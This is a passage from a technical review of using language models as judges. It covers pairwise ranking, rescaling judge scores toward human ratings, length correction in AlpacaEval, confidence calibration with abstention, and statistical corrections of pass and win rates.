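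PairS avoids comparing every pair by working like merge sort, a standard method for sorting a list. It starts with short ranked lists and combines them by repeatedly comparing the best remaining text from each. If A beats B and B beats C, the judge often does not need to compare A with C, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with *N* log *N* instead of *N*², where *N* is the number of texts.

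This shortcut fails if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. PairS therefore keeps several possible rankings when the judge is unsure about a comparison, and finally chooses the one with the highest product of probabilities for neighbouring texts:

*L* = *P*(first beats second) × *P*(second beats third) × …

The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged over the qualities in each dataset. G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighting each by its probability.

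| Dataset | Direct scoring | G-Eval | PairS |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Room (news summaries) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| HANNA (stories) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

PairS improved the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.09 over direct scoring, while G-Eval made little difference. This gain appeared in a strong judge, unlike most of the gains from rebalancing. However, PairS barely improved on direct scoring for the factual consistency of SummEval summaries, with a correlation of 0.47 against 0.46. People had given 86.7% of those summaries the top score, so most comparisons had no clear winner.

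PairS needs answers that the judge can sensibly compare, such as replies to the same question. Replies from different conversations may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues tested PairS on summaries and stories, so the size of any gain on chatbot dialogue is unknown.

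## Does rescaling GPT-4's scores bring them closer to human scores?

Rescaling can bring a judge's scores closer to human scores, but it does not make the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones. *Quantiles, Not Points* tested 17 ways of rescaling scores from GPT-5 and three other judges. The best methods cut the average error by about 30%, while the median Spearman correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494.

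Most rescaling uses a strictly increasing map, such as the straight line with a positive slope described earlier, which keeps every answer in the same order. Rank correlations and pairwise winners depend only on that order, so they cannot change. The mean absolute error and the rate of exact agreement depend on the scores' actual values, so both can improve.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge's scores have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, while human scores for the same answers have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. A straight line that matches both figures is

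*t*(*c*) = 6 + 2 × (*c* − 8) = 2*c* − 10

Rescaling turns a 9 into an 8 and a 7 into a 4. If people gave these two answers 8 and 4, the new scores match theirs exactly. But if people gave them 4 and 8, GPT-4 ranked the answers in the wrong order, and stretching its scores increases the total error from 6 points to 8.

The best line therefore depends on how well the judge's scores correlate with human ones. If *r* is Pearson's correlation, and *s*ₕ and *s*ⱼ are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, there are two common choices of slope:

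matching the spread: *s*ₕ / *s*ⱼ

least squares: *r* × *s*ₕ / *s*ⱼ

Least squares minimises the average squared error, so when the correlation is weak, it pulls every score towards the human average. The table applies both lines to the example and gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) for each.

| | Error if *r* = 0.8 | Error if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2.4 | 2.8 |
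| Mean and spread matched | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Least squares | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Every answer given a 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When the correlation (*r*) between the judge's scores and human scores is below 0.5, as it was for GPT-4o on some dialogue datasets, rescaling the judge's scores to match the human spread gives larger errors than giving every answer the human average. Least-squares rescaling avoids this problem but bunches the scores together. At *r* = 0.3, a 9 becomes 6.6 and a 7 becomes 5.4.

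### Linear, isotonic and quantile maps

A linear map has only two numbers to estimate, so it needs the fewest human labels. Least squares needs human and judge scores for the same answers, while matching the mean and spread can use scores for different answers. With only a few labels, one unusual answer can tilt the line. A line also cannot correct a judge that scores bad answers accurately but average ones too high.

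Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing map from judge scores to human scores with the smallest squared error. It starts from the average human score at each judge score and merges neighbours that are out of order. Suppose the human averages are 4, 6, 5 and 8 for answers that the judge scored 6, 7, 8 and 9. The method merges the middle two groups, and if they are equally large, judge scores of 7 and 8 both become 5.5. Isotonic regression can fit a curved relationship, but it needs paired scores across the whole scale. With few human scores, the steps in the map may reflect chance.

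A quantile map matches positions in the two distributions. If 30% of the judge's scores are 7 or lower and 30% of human scores are 4 or lower, a 7 becomes a 4. In symbols,

*g*(*j*) = *F*ₕ⁻¹(*F*ⱼ(*j*))

where *F*ⱼ and *F*ₕ give the share of judge and human scores at or below a given value. This map doesn't need paired scores either. It is least reliable at the ends of the scale, where a few answers can determine the result, and it gives a weak judge the full human spread whether or not its order is right.

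Isotonic and quantile maps never reverse the order of two answers, but they can give different scores the same new value, and these ties can change a rank correlation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, applied isotonic regression to the scores of ten judges. Kendall's tau for Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores of summary completeness fell from 0.62 to 0.54, partly because many 5s became 4s. On another dataset, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a tau of 0.32, but the map gave every answer the same score, so no correlation remained.

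A cap on the scale can also narrow the range of scores. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), model judges gave lower scores than a panel of medical experts. Isotonic regression raised the models' average score to match the experts', but no score could go above 5, so the scores ended up closer together.

Rescaling is sure to preserve the order of answers only if they share a map. Li and colleagues fitted a separate map for each dataset. After rescaling, Gemini 2.5 Flash's tau for completeness fell on all three datasets, by amounts ranging from slight to substantial, but rose from 0.46 to 0.51 on the pooled data because the maps had shifted whole datasets relative to one another.

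Applying the same increasing function to every score can also reverse the order of two chatbots' averages, unless the function is a straight line. Suppose chatbot X scores 6 and 6, and chatbot Y scores 3 and 8, so X leads by 6.0 to 5.5. A curved function that leaves 3 unchanged, lowers 6 to 5 and raises 8 to 9 puts Y ahead by 6.0 to 5.0.

### How large are the gains?

*Quantiles, Not Points* used 62,621 judge scores on five datasets, one of which contained multi-turn dialogue. All scores were on a five-point scale, and the researchers kept 30% of the data for testing. The table gives median results, with the raw figures calculated from the reported improvements. The "distribution gap" is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average difference between scores in the same position when each set is sorted from lowest to highest.

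| | Mean absolute error | Distribution gap | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile map | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Linear map (least squares) | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic map | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

All three maps made the scores more accurate on average, but only the quantile map brought their distribution closer to the human one. The isotonic map widened the gap, as expected from a method that pulls uncertain scores towards the average. The quantile map's small lead on error is less certain, because the study appears to report each method's best result as it received more data, and the isotonic map was tested only once.

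The maps needed little data. Methods that learned from one label or small batch at a time were typically about 2% worse after 100 labels than after the whole pool, and about as good after 200. More flexible maps need more data. Morandi found that with 100 labels, a linear correction reproduced the distribution of human scores better than a neural network that could reshape the whole distribution, but with 1,500 labels the neural network did better on every measure.

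Adding more labels did not solve the problem of using one rescaling for different kinds of task. Every method performed poorly on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own scoring criteria. A 4 for safe behaviour and a 4 for planning may need different corrections. Rescaling also requires stable human scores. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that when human scores are unstable, the instructions to the human raters also need to be improved.

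Rescaling also brought the error of weaker judges closer to that of strong ones. It closed 84% of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. This makes the small model more useful for estimating scores, but does not show that it ranks answers as well as GPT-5.

A much larger gain comes from van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*. They report an average improvement in agreement of 142% across 29 tasks and three judges (Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama-3 70B), with up to 100 human-labelled examples per task. Their formula finds a matrix *W* that turns judge labels (*Z*) into human labels (*Y*):

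minimise ‖*ZW* − *Y*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖²

Each row of *Z* and *Y* has a 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the others. Because *λ* is tiny, the result is close to a lookup table that replaces each judge label with the label people most often gave to the same items. The table need not preserve the order of the judge's scores. If people most often gave a 5 to answers the judge scored 4, and a 4 to those it scored 5, the method would swap the two scores.

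The 142% is a relative gain, and it comes mostly from a few tasks where agreement started very low. Claude's agreement on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 79.7%, a gain of almost 1,700%. Its agreement on classifying medical advice rose from 5.6% to 79.9%, largely because Claude had written "non-serious" where a nurse wrote "not medical". Without these two tasks, Claude's average gain falls from 117% to about 14%.

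Even the large gains may not reflect better judgement. On fluency, all three judges ended at about 80% agreement with people. That would happen if people gave most summaries the same score and the table converted nearly every judge score to that one. The judges' scores would then often match people's but barely distinguish one summary from another.

### A shared scale without shared judgement

Züfle and colleagues used recordings of 1,636 conversations to put different judges' scores on a common scale. The conversations were between strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes, and each had a success score based on the speakers' answers to a survey afterwards. Four open models, none from OpenAI, scored the conversations from 0 to 10. The highest Spearman correlation between a model's scores and the success scores was only 0.32.

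The researchers then chose 32 conversations as an anchor set. Calibrating a new judge means running it on these 32 and fitting a straight line with a positive slope between its scores and the human ones. The researchers picked the set by trying 1,000 random subsets and keeping the one that worked best for the other judges.

On conversations outside the anchor set, the average gap between the judge and human distributions was 0.69 before calibration. Matching the mean and standard deviation reduced it to 0.48, and fitting the line to minimise the gap reduced it to 0.41. Matching only the lowest and highest scores increased it to 0.81, probably because that method depends entirely on extreme cases. The researchers recommend matching the mean and standard deviation, which takes one simple formula.

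They next tested whether the same lines would work on a different kind of conversation, using 200 recordings that were not part of the calibration. In each recording, a person called either a human agent or one of four AI voice systems to book a flight for two people or reschedule one passenger. The table shows the average gap between the judges' own score distributions.

| Quality | Raw scores | Mean and spread matched | Line fitted to minimise the gap |
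|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 1.44 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| How human the agent sounded | 3.08 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Ability to complete the task | 2.31 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

The gaps shrank by a factor of about 3 to 10, so the judges now used similar scales. But they were poor at choosing the better conversation. Human raters had compared conversations in pairs and found a clear winner on task success in 260 of them. The best judge picked that winner 64.7% of the time, and the others between 38.4% and 54.4%. Guessing would score 50%, and always choosing the shorter conversation scored 65.0%. Human raters agreed with one another 84.2% of the time.

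The results for how human the agent sounded were similar. The duration rule scored 60.4% and people scored 86.7%. The only judge to beat the rule was Phi-4 given the audio, which scored 67.2%.

Calibration could not have improved these figures, because it didn't change how each judge ranked the conversations. The gap between the judges' score distributions can also be small even when they disagree. For example, two judges could each give half the conversations a 6 and half an 8, which makes the gap zero, while disagreeing about every conversation. A map that gave every conversation a 7 would also reduce the gap to zero.

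### Using more than the score

A correction can change the order of answers if it uses information besides the judge's score. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about each conversation between a user and an IT help system. One was about how satisfied the user would be, and the others covered qualities such as conciseness and the use of sources. They then trained a small neural network to predict each annotator's satisfaction score, from 1 to 4, using 741 ratings of conversations with simulated users, and tested it on 223 conversations with real users.

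| Prediction | Root-mean-square error | Pearson's *r* |
|---|---|---|
| The average human score every time | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's satisfaction score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same score, calibrated for each annotator | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine answers, calibrated for each annotator | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Calibrating the satisfaction score alone was barely better than guessing the same score for every conversation. Adding the other eight questions helped much more, because two conversations with the same satisfaction score could differ on the other qualities.

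However, the size of that improvement is doubtful. A prediction with correlation *r* must have an error of at least √(1 − *r*²) times the standard deviation of the human scores. On the simulated conversations, where the constant guess also had an error of 0.82, the full method had a correlation of 0.40, so its error should have been at least 0.75. The paper reports 0.396. Both figures could be right if the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each annotator, but the paper does not describe it that way.

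Rescaling can also use the annotator's identity as extra information. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses a separate quantile map for each user, based on that person's earlier ratings. The map keeps scores in the same order within each block of a user's conversation, but a 4 from a generous user and a 4 from a strict one can become very different scores.

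Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, correct for features of the answer, such as its length. In simplified form, their model is

judge's score = *β* × human score + *γ* × feature

so the corrected score is (judge's score − *γ* × feature) / *β*. Suppose *β* is 1 and the judge adds half a point per 100 words beyond what people would. If it gives a 400-word answer 8 and a 100-word answer 7, the corrected scores are 6 and 6.5, and the shorter answer now wins. The researchers estimate *γ* from human labels, so it measures how much *more* the judge rewards a feature than people do. The method improved agreement with human ratings for six judges on BiGGen Bench and Chatbot Arena data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also found that including length in the correction made rankings more accurate.

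### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction of this kind uses no human labels. It applies to version 2.0 of *AlpacaEval*, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Chatbots could raise their win rates by writing longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when the researchers told it to answer concisely and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

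Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

*P*(chatbot wins) = logistic[model + *φ* × tanh(Δ/*s*) + instruction]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term measures how good the chatbot is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some requests being harder than others. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *φ* measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph affects the verdict less than the one before.

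To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities. Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.8. The chatbot's chance of winning is then logistic(0.4), or about 60%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), or about 40%.

With this correction, the win rates for concise and detailed answers moved to 41.9% and 51.6%. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots, although the increase was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which gave short answers, rose 20places, while one open model whose answers were more than twice as long fell eight.

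The correction created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a chatbot's bad answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributed their failure to length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave them a corrected win rate of 25.9%, compared with 3.7% uncorrected. A penalty on large values of *φ* lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

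A more basic objection is that people often want detail. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* found that length affects verdicts through the amount of information in an answer, which users may value. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that removing a feature both people and judges value can widen the gap between their verdicts. In the earlier example, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the judge 75%. If the two chatbots differ only in length, setting the length term to zero lowers the judge's figure to 50%, which changes it from 13 points above the human figure to 12 points below.

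Dubois and colleagues accept that length also affects human judgements, which is why *AlpacaEval* originally didn't correct for it. They later added a correction because developers could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers in ways that the team thought would work less well on people. They cite the higher correlation with the Arena as evidence that the correction helps, but acknowledge that comparing answers as if they had the same length is a simplifying assumption.

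The Arena result is a reasonable defence of using the length correction to rank the chatbots of early 2024, when many open models wrote long answers. But a partial correction might have matched the voters even better, so the result does not show that length should have zero weight. The right weight also varies by task. In Züfle and colleagues' pairs of conversations between strangers, the longer one was more successful 61.3% of the time, but in the pairs of calls about flights, the shorter one usually was. A length correction meant to match people's preferences on a task therefore needs human labels from that task.

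## Can a judge tell when people will disagree with it?

GPT-4 can predict only to a limited extent when people will disagree with its verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo's confidence tends to be higher for verdicts that people agree with, but it is far too high overall. With better confidence estimates, a researcher can discard doubtful verdicts, which raises agreement on the remaining comparisons but can leave many unjudged.

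### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of confidence calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher groups verdicts with similar confidence, finds the gap between confidence and actual agreement in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

ECE = Σ (*nᵢ* / *N*) × |agreement*ᵢ* − confidence*ᵢ*|

| Judge's confidence | Verdicts | Match people | Gap |
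|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 300 | 65% | 5 points |
| 55% | 200 | 55% | 0 points |

This judge has an ECE of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.115.

A judge can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. People agree with 65.5% of all the verdicts in the table, so a judge that always reported 65.5% confidence would have an ECE of 0. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a verdict people agree with has higher confidence than one they reject. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

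### Three sources of confidence

Token probabilities come from the model's own calculations. Before writing its verdict, a language model computes a score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the labels A and B have scores *a* and *b*, then

*p*(A) = *eᵃ* / (*eᵃ* + *eᵇ*)

and the confidence is the larger of *p*(A) and *p*(B). A lead of three points gives 95%.

Stated confidence is a number that the judge writes when prompted for one. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested two kinds of wording, asking the judge either how confident it was or how likely its answer was to be correct.

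Repeated sampling uses the share of runs that give the same verdict. If eight of ten runs favour A, the confidence is 80%.

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so the two are not interchangeable. Earlier studies disagree about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how researchers compare them, even for the same answers.

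*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) and *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested judges against human preferences. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested them against the objectively correct answers in JudgeBench. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used quality scores stored with a dataset, which may not come from people. The table shows the ECE for each method.

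| Judge | Study | Token probability | Stated confidence | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Jung and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.22 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Badshah and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| GPT-4o | Tian and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | Tian and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Tian and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | Landesberg | 0.27 | 0.12 | – |

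GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 72% of the *AlpacaEval* comparisons. If nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 94%. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.64 for token probabilities and only 0.55 for stated confidence.

A confidence measure can have a lower ECE than another and still be useless for finding a judge's mistakes. On Chatbot Arena votes, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its token probabilities, but its AUROC was 0.48, which is no better than chance. The token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.71.

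The JudgeBench results may exaggerate overconfidence. One judge, Mistral-Nemo, was right only 20% of the time, while random guessing between two answers should be right about 50% of the time. The scoring may have counted other failures as errors, such as verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was swapped.

### How *Trust or Escalate* works

Jung and colleagues designed a system that gives a verdict only when people are likely to agree with it:

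1. The judge imitates several annotators. Each of five prompts contains five comparisons with an annotator's choices, and the judge predicts that annotator's verdict on a new comparison. If the five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.70.
2. The researcher uses human-labelled comparisons, 500 in the main experiments, to find the lowest confidence at which the judge is still reliable enough.
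3. Below that threshold, the judge abstains.
4. A stronger judge with its own threshold takes over the case. The researchers started with Mistral-7B, then used GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo also abstains, the case gets no verdict.

The simulated annotators cut GPT-4 Turbo's ECE on *AlpacaEval* from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. When the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones, the ECE still fell to 0.113, about 85% of the full reduction. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating people.

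To set the threshold, the researcher starts near 100% confidence and tests lower and lower values. If *k* of the *n* verdicts above a threshold disagree with people, the test calculates a cautious upper limit on the true disagreement rate:

*R*⁺ = the largest *R* for which *P*(Binomial(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ *δ*

Here *δ* is the risk the researcher accepts of setting the threshold too low. Suppose the target is 80% agreement and *δ* is 0.1. If 12 of 100 verdicts disagree with people, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 17%. This is below the 20% allowed, so the threshold passes. If a lower threshold gives 34 disagreements in 200 verdicts, the observed rate is 17%, but the upper limit is about 21%. That threshold fails, and the researcher keeps the last one that passed. With three judges, the researcher splits the accepted risk equally among the three sets of tests.

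### The guarantee and its price

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of labelled comparisons,

*P*(verdict matches the human label | the system gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − *α*

where *α* is the disagreement rate the researcher will tolerate. With *δ* = 0.1, at least nine in ten labelled samples should produce a system that meets the target. The guarantee covers accepted verdicts as a whole, so agreement may be lower for some kinds of question. The human label is a majority vote where several people voted, with the limits of any pooled label, but on Chatbot Arena it is one person's vote.

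The proof assumes that the labelled and new comparisons are independent draws from the same source. This assumption could fail if the new comparisons are in a different language or on a different subject.

On 5,200 Arena comparisons without ties, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with voters 77.8% of the time when it judged every comparison. It reached the 80% target in only 13.9% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The cascade of judges reached the target in 90.5% of splits, at about a fifth of the cost, although its average agreement was only 2.4 points higher, at 80.2%. It also left 22.4% of comparisons unjudged.

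Higher targets cost more. The next table comes from a test in which the new comparisons involved different chatbots from the labelled ones.

| Target agreement | Average agreement | Comparisons judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The method therefore worked on unfamiliar chatbots, although the questions still came from the Arena. On Auto-J, a benchmark that includes ties, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people only 63.2% of the time, and the cascade had to leave 57% of comparisons unjudged to reach 80% agreement.

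Another assumption is that agreement rises with confidence. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this was not always true for GPT-4. They also tested the method with two cascades of open models and a target of 85%. The cascades met the target in 90% and 74% of runs on Arena data, but in only 47% and 37% on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

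They attribute such failures to confidence that does not track agreement. This probably does not fully explain them, because the tests run in a fixed order and stop at the first failed test, so uneven confidence should reduce the number of accepted verdicts without breaking the guarantee. The cause remains unclear, so it would be sensible to check a chosen threshold on fresh human labels.

*SCOPE* accepts more verdicts than *Trust or Escalate* because its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the error rate below the target on average over possible labelled samples, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too low. For a 10% error limit, *SCOPE* allows nine errors among 100 accepted verdicts in the labelled sample, while the test in *Trust or Escalate* allows five with *δ* = 0.1 and a single judge.

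*SCOPE* also averages token probabilities over both orders of the answers. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, its confidence in A is 0.70. Like Wang and colleagues' entropy rule for deciding when to use human annotators, averaging treats a change between orders as a sign of uncertainty.

### What happens to the cases left out

Abstaining raises agreement for the same reason that excluding a judge's ties does: it removes hard cases without improving any verdict.

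Low confidence partly reflects disagreement among people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new votes on each of 600 Arena comparisons. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority when the system gave a verdict, compared with 82% when it abstained. That 82% is still above the 75% expected on average if three people voted at random, so people shared a preference on many of the comparisons where the system abstained.

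Leaving out cases can change the result of a benchmark. Suppose a judge accepts 80 comparisons and leaves out 20. If people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y in 44 of the accepted comparisons and four of the others, X wins 55% of the accepted comparisons but only 48% of all 100.

Dropping comparisons in which a judge's two scores are close may affect contests between the best chatbots most. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026), eight recent open models scored pairs of Arena answers. The median gap between the scores was about 0.61 points when both chatbots were in the top quarter, and 1.54 when one was in the top quarter and the other in the bottom. A rule that dropped small gaps would therefore remove many of the comparisons that decide first place.

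Their alternative keeps every comparison and converts the score gap *s* into a probability:

*P*(A wins) = logistic(*βs*)

The researchers used human votes to fit *β*, which sets how much a lead in the judge's scores raises a chatbot's chance of winning. If *β* is 0.5, a one-point lead counts as a 62% chance of winning and a six-point lead as 95%, while an ordinary leaderboard counts both as full wins. With these probabilities, the chatbots' ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 17.9 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. With ordinary wins, losses and ties, the average error ranged from 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. An error of 17.9 points would give one of two evenly matched chatbots a predicted win rate of about 53%.

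### Calibration within groups

A judge can be well calibrated on average and badly calibrated for particular kinds of answer. Suppose it gives 200 verdicts with 80% confidence:

| Judge's choice | Verdicts | Confidence | Match people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 100 | 80% | 65% |
| Shorter answer | 100 | 80% | 95% |
| All | 200 | 80% | 80% |

The ECE is 0, but the judge is overconfident when it chooses the longer answer and underconfident when it chooses the shorter one. A confidence threshold would not separate the two groups. The same problem arises if a judge is overconfident in one model's answers and underconfident in those of others.

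*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), from October, introduces a correction called CaLLM. Its aim, in simplified form, is

average of (human vote − confidence) ≈ 0

within every group and every range of confidence. The vote is 1 if people prefer the first answer and 0 otherwise, and the confidence is the judge's probability that the first answer is better.

CaLLM starts with the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the text of the two answers differs. It searches human-labelled comparisons for groups where the confidence is too high or too low, and adjusts it for those groups. The researcher does not have to name the groups in advance.

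The main experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. To measure the error in a group, the researchers ordered its comparisons by confidence, kept a running total of the differences between votes and confidence, and took the range of that total. The table shows the largest error for each type of group, as a percentage.

| Type of group | Arena, before | Arena, after | MT-Bench, before | MT-Bench, after |
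|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer | 16.1 | 3.7 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Length | 16.2 | 4.5 | 16.2 | 13.5 |
| Model family | 16.1 | 2.6 | 12.0 | 11.9 |

The three starting errors on the Arena data are almost identical, which suggests that much of the problem was general overconfidence. A single correction for all comparisons could remove some of that overconfidence. But CaLLM left smaller errors than two standard corrections of this kind in all 14 combinations of dataset and group type, so it also corrected differences between groups. Adding information about which answers were longer reduced the remaining length error on the Arena data by 43%.

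The method needs many labels. The Arena set had 53,800 comparisons, with four-fifths available for fitting the correction in each test. MT-Bench had only 709, and the improvement there was small.

Unlike abstention, CaLLM can improve individual verdicts. If a judge gives a long answer a 60% chance of winning, but people prefer such answers only 45% of the time, CaLLM reverses the verdict. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on the Arena data and by an average of 4.6 points across five datasets. Some of this gain may come from learning people's preferences directly from the texts rather than from correcting the judge's confidence.

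CaLLM may miss a bias that its summary of the texts does not capture, and its corrections are less reliable for rare groups. It also learns any flaws in the human labels, so if voters overlook mistakes in long, fluent answers, CaLLM can make the judge more confident in those answers.

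## Can a small set of human labels correct a benchmark result?

A few hundred human labels can remove most of a judge's bias from a pass rate or win rate, but they seldom make the judge a cheap substitute for people. In most tests on chatbots, doubling the number of human labels would have improved precision more than adding the judge's verdicts did.

Unlike a score map, which converts the score of every answer, these corrections change only the final figure.

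### Working back from the judge's error rates

The classical correction uses two measures of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of answers people approve that the judge also approves. Specificity is the share of answers people reject that the judge also rejects. If the true rate is the share that people would approve, then

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

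Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 approves 66% of a chatbot's answers. The true rate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6, or 60%.

The denominator is Youden's *J*, here 0.6. Dividing by it multiplies any sampling error in the observed rate by about 1.7. With 1,000 answers, the 95% margin of error grows from 2.9 points to 4.9. For a judge with a *J* of 0.2, the correction would multiply the sampling error by five.

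The margin is wider still because the researcher has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues account for both sources of uncertainty:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate on *n* answers, *θ* the corrected rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. People approved *m*₁ of the answers in the labelled set and rejected *m*₀. With 100 of each, the margin of error in the example is 9.7 points, about twice the margin calculated from the test answers alone. In simulations with the same error rates and sample sizes, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost always missed it, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

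They also propose a rule for dividing the labels between the two groups:

*m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)]

For the chatbot above, 200 labels split almost evenly, with 94 rejected answers and 106 approved. If the judge approved only 42% of answers, which corresponds to a true rate of 20%, the rule would give 141 rejected answers and 59 approved. That would make the interval about 12% shorter than an even split would. A small pilot sample supplies the first estimates of the error rates. But nobody knows which group an answer belongs to until a person has labelled it, so the rule is most useful to a researcher with an archive of labelled answers.

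The correction also works with more than two possible verdicts. If the judge can call a tie, the researcher has to estimate six error rates instead of two, which takes more human labels.

### When human labels alone do better

A researcher with 200 human labels could ignore the judge and report the share of answers that people approved. For the chatbot with a true approval rate of 60%, the margin of error would be 6.8 points. The error-rate correction would have a margin of about 8.6 points even with unlimited judge verdicts, so using this judge makes the estimate less precise.

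Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity both equal *q*, and the samples are large, the true rate must lie within

½ ± √[½ − 1/(4(2*q* − 1)²)]

This condition can be met only if *q* is above about 0.854. With *q* = 0.9, the correction helps for true rates between 17% and 83%. On Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on *AlpacaEval*, where the task was to estimate GPT-4's win rate.

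The extra noise can also make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by their win rates on Arena data, using 10% of the human votes to estimate the judges' errors. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the votes and counted how often the whole ranking matched the human one.

| Judge | Correct ranking, raw verdicts | Correct ranking, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
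| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes as labels | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the two judges whose raw verdicts usually gave the wrong order. It did more harm than good for GPT-4.1, whose raw verdicts usually gave the right order, until it used more labels.

### When error rates differ between chatbots

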